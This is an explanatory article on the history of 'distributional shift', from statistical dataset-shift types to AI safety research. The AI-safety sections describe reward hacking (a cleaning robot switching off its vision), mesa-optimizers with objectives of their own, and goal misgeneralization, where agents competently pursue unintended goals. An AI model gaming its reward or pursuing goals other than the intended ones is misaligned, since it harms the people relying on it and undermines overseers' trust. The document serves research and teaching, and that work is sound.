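# "Distributional shift" in AI safety: the history of the term and its meanings

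## What did the term mean in statistics and machine learning?

Distributional shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it later has to process. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's email has to sort this year's, or a medical model trained on one hospital's patients is used at another. Statisticians first studied this mismatch under other names, and machine-learning researchers began studying it seriously in the 2000s. In 2016 the phrase became the name of a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and it has since gained meanings beyond the statistical definition.

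### What a test score depends on

A model of the ordinary, "supervised" sort learns from examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (a patient's age and test readings, say) with the right answer $y$ (ill or healthy). A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs, and pairs of input and answer, turn up in a given setting. One hospital sees mostly pensioners, another mostly students. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ covers input and answer together, and it splits into two factors:

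$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how probable each answer is for that input.

Textbook methods assume that all examples, in training and in use, are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls this "an ideal situation rarely met in practice". The assumption lets developers use a test score to predict how often a model will err in use. They hold back some labelled examples during training and score the finished model on them. If future cases come from the same distribution, the error rate on the held-back examples differs from the future error rate only by chance. Ninety errors in 1,000 held-back cases give an estimate of 9%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. A million cases would cut the margin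 to under a tenth of a point. But no test set, however large, supports a prediction about a hospital whose patients follow a different distribution.

### The formal types

Dataset shift, which recent writers mostly call distribution shift, is the general case. The joint distributions differ:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

That definition doesn't indicate what changed or what to do about it. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) therefore sorted shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

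- Covariate shift: $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then meets cartoons.
- Prior probability shift, or label shift: $P_{\text{train}}(y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y)$, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In the flu season the disease produces its usual symptoms, but more of the patients have it.
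- Concept shift, or concept drift: $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$, while $P(x)$ stays the same. A user comes to regard as spam the newsletters that used to be welcome.

In the flu example, a given cough is more likely to mean flu when flu becomes more common, so $P(y \mid x)$ also changes, even though the disease itself does not. For this reason, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tied their definitions to causes. They reserved "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the answer, and "prior probability shift" for problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In problems of the second kind, their "concept shift" is a change in $P(x \mid y)$ while $P(y)$ stays fixed. Many later writers drop the causal condition and use only the formulas.

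### A worked example

A diagnostic model might err on 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. Younger patients make up 80% of the training data but only 20% of the patients the model is used on. If, within each age group, the distribution of readings and their relationship to illness are the same in both populations, only the mix of ages differs, and the change is a covariate shift.

$$\text{training mix: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 9\%$$

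$$\text{mix in use: } 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 25\% = 21\%$$

The error rate more than doubles, and the model is exactly what it was.

A developer who knows the ages of the new patients, but none of their diagnoses, can work out the 21% in advance. The tool is the importance weight, the ratio of how common an input is in use to how common it was in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

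For younger patients the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and for older patients it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Among 1,000 labelled patients held back from the training data, 800 are younger, with 40 errors, and 200 are older, with 50 errors. The weighted errors total 40 × 0.25 + 50 × 4 = 210 in 1,000, or 21%. This estimate is less precise because it depends almost entirely on the 200 older patients. Weighting increases the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to about 5.

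The calculation gives the wrong error rate if $P(y \mid x)$ changes as well. Suppose that among older patients in the new hospital, the same readings more often go with a different diagnosis, and the model errs on 40% of these patients. The true error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%, but the estimate is still 21% because the weights depend only on the ages, which are the same as before. Watching the inputs more closely would not help. In an experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, the researchers swapped the class labels and left the inputs untouched. Accuracy collapsed, but the output of a detector designed to detect harmful shift stayed at its no-shift level. Its output changed visibly on only one dataset, where the sampling method had accidentally altered the inputs slightly. When the researchers changed the proportions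 of the classes instead, the detector signaled harmful shift wherever the inputs changed enough, even though accuracy barely fell.

It also fails if the training data held no older patients. Their weight would be 0.8/0, and there would be no error rate to apply it to. Since the model might be right about every older patient or about none, the overall error rate could lie anywhere from 1% to 81%. Lenders routinely have this problem because a bank learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out. The definitions themselves also start to fail here, since $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ has no value for inputs that never occurred in training and we therefore can't say whether it has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point about mismatched input ranges in general and proposes a new definition of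 concept shift that avoids the problem.

### Where the names came from, and what people disputed

"Covariate shift" comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a statistics paper written with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. Shimodaira used the weights to fit a model, whereas the worked example used them only to score one. The paper shows that if the chosen family of models cannot express the true relation between $x$ and $y$, the best weight, given enough data, is the ratio given above. If the family can express that relation, the ordinary unweighted fit is best. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on which stretch of the curve matters, but a model able to follow the curve can fit every stretch at once.

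Shimodaira later recalled that the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari asked at a Tokyo workshop why the idea was called covariate shift. The answer was that Shimodaira had needed a title for the paper. Shimodaira also described covariate shift as a special form of what statisticians had long called selection bias or incomplete data.

That recollection appears in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), an MIT Press volume that grew out of a workshop at a 2006 machine-learning conference. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the book with the first use of "dataset shift". Its contributors disagreed about how much covariate shift mattered. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter, thought that in principle it should not affect a prediction. For example, if a smoking ban changes other people's habits, the lung-cancer risk of someone who smokes as much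 as before stays the same. On this view, weighting only saves computation, by letting a simple model suffice for the region that matters. Masashi Sugiyama replied that nobody knows in advance which model is rich enough, and that choosing one requires estimating the error of models that are too simple. Without weights, he argued, those estimates are badly biased. Arthur Gretton reported that, with plenty of data and careful model selection, the weighted and unweighted versions differed little, and that weighting was not always better.

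Shai Ben-David raises a more fundamental objection in the same volume. In any realistic problem, the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, so the same input will hardly ever occur in both training and use. Suppose every training example has the label 1 and every later example the label 0. One fixed rule could have produced both sets, with the training data coming from the region where the rule gives 1 and the later data from the region where it gives 0. This satisfies the definition of covariate shift, but nothing learned from training carries over. The condition that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same is therefore useful in practice only if the relation between $x$ and $y$ is also restricted, for instance to be close to linear. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook with the cats and dogs, makes the general point that learning a robust classifier is impossible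 without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

Ben-David seems clearly right about this. The worked example came out well because all patients were put into two groups and each group was assumed to be the same everywhere. That assumption could not have come from the data. Philosophers call this difficulty "projectability", the question of which past regularities we may carry over to new cases. In his chapter *Projection and Projectability*, David Corfield connects it to dataset shift by asking what it means for two sets of data to come from different distributions.

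In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that researchers used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. For dataset shift in general they found "concept drift", "changes of classification", "changing environments", "contrast mining", "fracture points" and "fractures between data". Covariate shift was also called "population drift", and one paper defined it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which the usual definition holds fixed. Nitesh Chawla was an author of both that paper and the 2012 review. The review was itself inconsistent. Its formal definition of prior probability shift holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, but its closing summary holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed instead. The summary also uses "dataset shift" only for cases outside the other types, although the paper had recommended it as the name for all of them.

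The review does not list "distributional shift" among the rival names, but by 2021, five years after the safety paper that used it as a heading, technical writers were treating it as another synonym. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives it as another term for dataset shift or domain shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "distributional shift" and "distribution shift" interchangeably, with the example of a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and then has to handle social-media comments. It adds that defining the term as any difference between the two distributions is too broad to be of practical use. Although the two forms have no agreed difference in meaning, it is convenient to use "distribution shift" for the statistical fact and "distributional shift" for the concept safety researchers developed from it.

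### Which kind turns up in practice

The simpler types of shift each hold one part of the distribution fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted that both parts can change at once. They wrote that researchers seldom studied such cases because the cases were rarer and were so hard as to be "impossible to solve" at the time.

The claim of rarity has not aged well. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), went looking for the shifts that occur in real tables of data. They took 5 datasets, drawn from the US census and from traffic records, and ran 22 learning methods in some 86,000 configurations. Then they split each loss of accuracy between a change in $P(x)$ and a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Changes in $P(y \mid x)$ were the most common cause, although the existing benchmarks concentrated on covariate shift. Accuracy fell by more than 8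 points in 169 pairings of a training population with a later one, and in 87.2% of those pairings a changed $P(y \mid x)$ accounted for over half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives the share "primarily" due to such changes as 80%, without stating a threshold.)

One of their tasks was to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Accuracy dropped by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and they traced 89% of the drop to a change in $P(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same answers go with different incomes in the two economies. To get a strong covariate shift like the one in the worked example above, they had to construct it from the census data. They trained on Californians of whom 80% were in the younger group and tested on a population with the proportions reversed. Accuracy dropped by 11.2 points, with none of the drop due to a change in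 $P(y \mid x)$.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing columns. A census table, for example, has no entry for the local cost of living. When such an unrecorded factor changes, the relation between the recorded inputs and the answer changes with it. The line between covariate shift and concept shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded. Adding the missing column may show that the inputs changed while their relation to the answer stayed the same. They expect strong changes in $P(y \mid x)$ to be less likely in images and text, because a picture of a cat, for instance, usually contains everything a person needs to label it. Their percentages describe tabular data, so it would be a mistake to apply them to language models.

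Wang, Liu and colleagues' enlarged version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (last revised in August 2025), covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 90,000 configurations of 45 methods. Changes in $P(y \mid x)$ were again the most prevalent, and algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) reports a smaller comparison that fits with these results. On nine datasets from two collections of real-world shifts, a pretrained model for tables and XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees, were both more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift, though nine datasets are too few to show that the type of shift was the reason.

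## How did it become a named AI safety problem in 2016?

A year before the phrase became the name of a safety problem, Jacob Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) argued that AI deserves the same safety engineering as a bridge and, more tentatively, that it deserves precautions beyond that. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, discussed changing distributions only under the first claim, as "ordinary engineering". A model optimized for one distribution can perform arbitrarily poorly when that distribution shifts. His example was a program for picking out names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on a similar-looking one. He discussed catastrophic risks, such as autonomous weapons or a very capable AI pursuing too narrow a goal, under a separate heading.

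*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put the fragile model and the badly chosen goal on a single list of problems. Its six authors, including Steinhardt, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They credited the 2015 essay and Paul Christiano's online writings as inspirations. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design, and thought researchers could study these in existing systems without speculating about superintelligence.

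### A correct objective and mistaken beliefs

The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its key concept is the training objective, the measure of success that training rewards.

- **The objective is wrong.** A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path (a "negative side effect"). A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision ("reward hacking").
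- **The objective is right but too costly to check often.** The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers ("scalable oversight").
- **The objective is right, and the learning process undoes it.** The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet ("safe exploration"), or it may carry habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous ("distributional shift").

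An accident belongs in the last group if the system would have behaved correctly with perfect beliefs, but poor data or a model too simple for the task gave it bad ones. Distributional shift therefore entered AI safety as a problem of mistaken belief. The classification does not obviously cover the later finding that training on a correct objective can still produce a system with the wrong goal.

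The abstract summarizes this group as "undesirable behavior during the learning process". That phrase fits the mop example better than the change of workplace, where the harm comes after training has ended. Dario Amodei gave a similar summary that August, in a conversation that Ariel Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. His comparison was with a child who has never touched a stove and may burn someone while learning about it.

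*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses more than one name for the problem. The abstract calls it "distributional shift", the overview calls it "Robustness to Distributional Shift", and the section on it is titled "Robustness to Distributional Change". That section cites the 2009 volume on dataset shift but does not use the term "dataset shift". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, uses "Robustness to Distributional Shift".

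### Silent failure

The formal set-up is familiar. A model is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$. Developers have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. The aim, however, is for the model both to perform well on $p^*$ often and to detect "when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a human.

The diagnostic model from the previous section shows why the second part matters. Among 1,000 patients at the new hospital, 200 are younger, with 10 errors, and 800 are older, with 200 errors. If the model reports high confidence in every answer, all 210 errors pass unnoticed. If it flags every older patient as unfamiliar, a doctor has the chance to catch 200 of them. The model's own error rate is 21% either way, so the error rate alone can't distinguish the dangerous version from the tolerable one. (The doctor does have to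 review 800 cases, which is not a small price.)

Amodei and colleagues took their real example from speech recognition. A system trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Some of them had seen this in systems they had trained. Similarly, if a system is confident in a wrong diagnosis, a human may never inspect that diagnosis.

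Mistakes are more dangerous when the system is an agent, meaning that it acts on its surroundings instead of only giving an answer. The factory-trained robot uses harsh chemicals on an office floor, or meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. An agent that runs a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power, and overload the grid. A safety check may not help if it is also a trained model. If the robot relies on its vision system to decide whether a route is clear, the check can fail in unfamiliar surroundings at the same time as the behavior it was supposed to guard.

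Amodei's example in Conn's transcript was Google's photo software, which had labelled people of color as gorillas. He said that the training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the software should have detected that the input was new and lowered its confidence. He also remarked that the network did not know the label was offensive. That points to the training objective as well, so the incident does not fit within just one of the paper's categories. An objective that counts every mislabelled photograph equally treats this error as no worse than mistaking a cat for a dog.

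The paper then considers what a system should do after it notices unfamiliar input, which the statistical definition doesn't cover. The natural answer is to ask a human, but in an emergency there may be no time, and when the output is complicated it may be unclear what to ask. An agent could also move closer to a speaker it can't hear, try a risky chemical reaction on a small scale under controlled conditions, or practice listening to accented speech. The paper describes these options as mostly unexplored, and they are probably the most original part of its discussion, because most of the remedies it reviews came from existing work in statistics and econometrics.

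### The remedies it weighed

Importance weighting, the correction for covariate shift described earlier, becomes very imprecise unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close together. Amodei and colleagues were more concerned about its assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. They called this assumption very strong and untestable, since checking it would require labels from $p^*$, which the developer lacks. Importance weighting can therefore fail without warning, just as the model can. This happened when the estimated error rate stayed at 21% while the true rate was 33%. One alternative is to assume label shift, where $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed instead. This assumption is often easier to test because it has consequences for the inputs, which developers can observe. But methods that rely on it are more affected by errors in the model of the data.

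Shimodaira had shown that a sufficiently flexible model does not need its training examples to be weighted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers the extreme case, a model family containing all possible computer programs. Even then, with finite data a learner can only choose among programs up to some length, and the true relation might need a longer one.

They were therefore interested in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example is a line with noise around it:

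$$y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$$

Here $\langle w^*, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the inputs and $v$ is noise. The condition on the right requires only that the noise average out to zero at every $x$. The line then gives the best prediction, by squared error, at each input, so it stays the best however the mix of inputs changes. Economists had developed many tools of this type. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expressed doubt about whether they would scale to complicated problems without becoming very conservative.

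Another approach, "unsupervised risk estimation", gives up on accurate predictions and tries only to find out how bad the predictions are, using unlabelled data from $p^*$. This sounds impossible, but a simple case shows how it can work. Take three classifiers that answer yes or no. Assume that each beats a coin toss and is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and that, given the true answer, their errors are independent. If classifiers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $a_i$ and $a_j$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and so their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies

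$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Suppose that in the new setting classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

and therefore $a_1 = 0.9$. The first classifier is right 90% of the time, and nobody had to label a single case. The weak point is independence. If all three learned from clean speech and mishear the same noisy words, they agree while wrong and the estimate comes out too high.

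Developers can also train a model on several distributions in the hope that if it handles all of them, it will handle a new one. One author had found that this helped in speech recognition. But it may not work, and the paper recommends testing such a model on distributions substantially different from any it was trained on, and keeping some way to detect inputs that are too novel for it.

The broadest proposal uses the idea of a contract from software engineering, which states the conditions under which a component will work. Most machine-learning systems have only an implicit contract, that they will perform well if the i.i.d. assumption holds. Amodei and colleagues considered this assumption hard to check, and wanted weaker contracts that are easier to reason about. A partially specified model offers such a contract, because only the aspects it specifies have to hold. Another contract might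 require that a robot can always return to a safe state by a known, cautious routine.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment based on the second half of its aim. Researchers would train a speech system on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy and accented speech. The system's confidence would have to be calibrated, even if its transcriptions were poor. For example, about 70% of the words it transcribed with 70% confidence should be right.

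### Lava and a shifted bridge

Olah had described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", which made the list acceptable to people who disagreed about most other things. In Conn's transcript, Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had praised the paper. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized it.

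In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned eight safety problems, including "distributional shift", into small games on a grid. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, cited the 2009 dataset-shift volume for this problem rather than the 2016 paper, which they cited for others. Their test for distributional shift was a "lava world", in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step, for at most 100 steps. It learns by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) on a single layout. The researchers then move the bridge over the lava up or down by one cell.

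They deliberately did not train the agent on many layouts, because the test layout would then have been one more example of a familiar kind. They thought an agent could succeed either by watching for the lava and steering around it or by learning from the start to keep as far from it as possible. The two standard learning algorithms they tried, Rainbow and A2C, did neither, averaging −72.5 and −78.5 points on the changed layout after a million training steps. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

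The game tests only half of the goal set out in the 2016 paper. An agent that recognized the strange layout and stayed by the wall until time ran out would score −100, below the average of the agents that behaved erratically. The agent has no human to ask and gets no reward for caution. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that in their games a safe agent that does nothing can score lower than an unsafe one that completes the task.

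"AI Safety Gridworlds" also distinguished specification problems from robustness problems, and later writers kept the distinction. In a specification problem, the reward the agent sees differs from what the designer wants. In a robustness problem the two are the same, but something else makes the reward hard to get. Distributional shift was classed as a robustness problem. The paper argued that specification problems probably deserve priority, because any agent has a reason to become more robust, but a faulty reward gives an agent no reason to correct it. Steinhardt had made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that an AI with false beliefs may notice that its predictions fail but might never get evidence that its values are wrong. The argument about incentives is sound, but it is less reassuring for agents like the ones in lava world, which had finished learning before the bridge moved,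 or for any agent that cannot recover from its first mistake.

Researchers still use the test, but what it measures has changed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version to four language models from 2025 that had no training on the game and were not told the goal. It was the hardest of the robustness games. The best of the four, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −6.54 points and GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12, against a possible score of about 40. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini moved up into the lava after wrongly reasoning that it was lined up with the gap. Because these models had never learned the original layout, their scores measure how well they read an unfamiliar map, not what happens to a learned habit when the map changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also departs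 from the 2017 design. It changes one of five components of a larger grid after 250 episodes and lets the agents keep learning, so it tests how they adapt.

### Robustness and monitoring

Steinhardt and John Schulman, another of the 2016 authors, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which gave a new list of four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Distributional shift no longer had its own heading, and the two parts of its 2016 aim fell under separate headings.

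Hendrycks and colleagues put performing well in strange conditions under robustness, now with an emphasis on rare and extreme events. Even a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. They wanted tests with shifts severe enough to be hard for humans too. They put knowing when performance is bad under monitoring, together with calibration and the detection of anomalous inputs. They wanted detectors that rarely raise false alarms, because operators who hear too many stop paying attention, as the doctor with 800 flagged patients would. At the time, detectors for large-scale images could not even reliably recognize random noise as anomalous.

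The robustness section also describes a different kind of error, in which an automated assistant that can book flights with a credit card books one to the wrong destination. Hendrycks and colleagues called such cases "competent errors". Unlike a speech recognizer that makes mistakes because of noise, the assistant completes every step of the booking successfully.

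## Why was it divided into failures of capability and failures of goals?

Safety researchers already had a way to distinguish competent errors, like the misbooked flight, from ordinary breakdowns. It came from *2-D Robustness*, a short note Vladimir Mikulik published in August 2019. Mikulik considered a system that does well in training and then faces a situation unlike those it was trained on. The system may break, or it may stay competent but achieve something other than the training objective. Both are failures of robustness, and the usual measure, how far the score falls in the new situation, doesn't distinguish between them.

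Mikulik therefore proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". In this view, more robustness is not always better, because skill that survives in a new situation helps only if the intended aim survives too. For some systems, total confusion might be preferable to skilled pursuit of the wrong aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen in an agent that plans with two learned parts, a "transition model" that predicts the results of each action and a "reward model" that scores those results. Better predictions would normally make the agent more robust, but if the scoring is systematically wrong, they make it better at reaching outcomes nobody wanted.

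The note grew out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Mikulik wrote with Evan Hubinger and others. That paper was about "mesa-optimizers", trained models that search for actions that do well by some objective of their own. Training selects such a model for its results, so its objective only has to agree with the training objective in situations that arise during training. Mikulik also acknowledged Paul Christiano's distinction between "benign" failures, where a system doesn't know how to handle a novel situation, and "malign" ones, where it applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Christiano had warned in 2018 that the two can't always be clearly separated. If a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the guess, its small misunderstanding leads it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

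### Hubinger's definitions

In November 2020 Hubinger defined the two axes in terms of a system's "behavioral objective", the goal it appears to pursue. Formally, this is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backward from the system's behavior to a reward that would explain it.

- **Capability robustness:** the system performs well on its behavioral objective even in situations unlike training.
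- **Objective robustness:** perfect pursuit of the behavioral objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the training objective.

Hubinger then connected them to safety by two implications:

$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

A system has impact alignment if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. It has intent alignment if pursuing its apparent goal perfectly would involve no such actions. A training objective has outer alignment if any system that performed perfectly on it, with unlimited data, would have intent alignment. The 2016 paper's assumption of a correct objective therefore satisfies only one of the three conditions on the left. The arrows run only one way because a system with a bad goal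 might still do no harm if it lacks the ability to achieve that goal.

The second implication is doubtful. A skilled, well-meaning AI researcher might unwittingly build an AI that causes a catastrophe. Because the researcher's intentions were good, under Hubinger's scheme the researcher must have lacked capability robustness, but it isn't clear in what sense that is true.

### The objection that the division collapses

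A deeper problem lies in the behavioral objective itself. In June 2021 a team that had just run the first experiments on objective robustness pointed out that if we read a system's goal off everything it does, in every situation, some goal will always fit perfectly. For example, we can write down a reward that simply copies the system's behavior:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system does } a \text{ in situation } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

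The lava-world agents that bumped into a wall for a whole episode score perfectly on this reward. No system can fail at a goal defined in this way, so every failure counts as a failure of objective robustness rather than capability. Measuring capability against the training objective doesn't separate the two kinds of failure either. An inept system also behaves as if it had some other objective, so every capability failure would also be an objective failure.

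Allowing for mistakes when inferring the goal requires a rule for telling a mistake from a strange preference. Behavior in training isn't enough to identify the goal, because many goals fit that behavior but imply different actions in new situations, which are the ones that matter.

The team gave up the clean boundary and replied that failures lie on a spectrum, from systems that flounder to systems that capably pursue the wrong goal. The second kind can do far more damage. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* suggested more practical ways to tell the two apart. Robots that plan by searching through possible movements often do badly on a reward that engineers wrote by hand, because the search is too hard. The goal is in the code, so nobody has to infer it. With other systems, researchers can adjust the training or the prompt slightly and see whether the missing ability appears.

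The objection defeats the definition because behavior alone can't determine a goal. A narrower definition that restricts which goals are possible is still usable, and Ben-David required a similar restriction for covariate shift.

The same team described two approaches to the wider problem. In Hubinger's objective-focused approach, researchers first look for an objective that would reward good behavior in every situation, then try to ensure that the system adopts it. In the generalization-focused approach, which Rohin Shah of DeepMind prefers, they first try to get good behavior in training, then try to ensure that the system never behaves catastrophically on any input.

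One strong argument for the second approach is that training never applies the objective outside the training distribution, so the scores it would have given elsewhere can't influence the resulting system. If a game always has a coin at the end of the level, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin trains it in the same way as rewarding it for reaching the end. The objective-focused approach is more useful if systems contain explicit goals that researchers can find by examining their internals. If a system instead runs on a mixture of habits that happened to work in training, describing its objective may not help much in predicting its behavior. In 2020, Shah also doubted that the two kinds of robustness would be clearly separate, and expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power.

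### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In testing they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. When the researchers also placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, this failure became much rarer. (One reader of their graph put it at about a third of the original rate.)

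An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of tests, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small margin may only reflect the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. On its own, the 59% could make the agent look like a mediocre coin collector. For this reason, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal, which is never used in training, to check that they can still pursue some goal.

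The result can also be described as a missing capability, since the agent never learned the skill of finding a coin wherever it lies. Langosco's team granted this but thought it more natural to say that the agent had robust skills and the wrong goal. Their description is more informative because, unlike the missing-capability description, it predicts that the agent will head for the end of the level.

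It is less clear that the agent had a single goal. It consisted of an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there.

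Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that avoids the collapse. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first explanation is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the second is that it is a device following some fixed rule $d$. The weights $\eta$, chosen before anyone sees the behavior, represent how plausible each reward or rule is. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward and its behavior is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

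The researchers tried this in a small grid where the only candidate goals were of the form "reach this square". They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a system that went to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.0674 for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. "Getting stuck" couldn't count as the second system's goal because it wasn't one of the candidates. They admitted that useful weights are hard to choose in larger environments and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

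*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives better evidence that goals can be more than a redescription of behavior. The study trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then tested them on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of them new. One score per object, fitted on some of the pairings, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the others. If an agent's choices were arbitrary, describing them would take a separate fact for each of the 276 pairings. Training had not required this consistency. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second round with a different target.

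### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the work at a 2021 conference workshop as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 conference paper used the term "goal misgeneralization" instead of "objective robustness failure". Shah, who had been wary of dividing robustness too sharply, proposed the new term. Langosco and colleagues adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, where the fault is in the training objective, and to avoid having two names for the same thing. Their conference slides compared goal misgeneralization with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the images the agent saw.

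*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller definition. In the new situation, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, and its behavior must not fit that goal but must fit some other one. The first condition, which Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks, excludes failures caused by missing capabilities. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a system capable of a task if a little tuning teaches it the task quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. The CoinRun agent probably qualifies, given how much difference it made to move the coin in 2% of the levels. But the agents trained on those levels met the moved coins during their original training, not in later tuning, so this isn't quite the test the definition requires.

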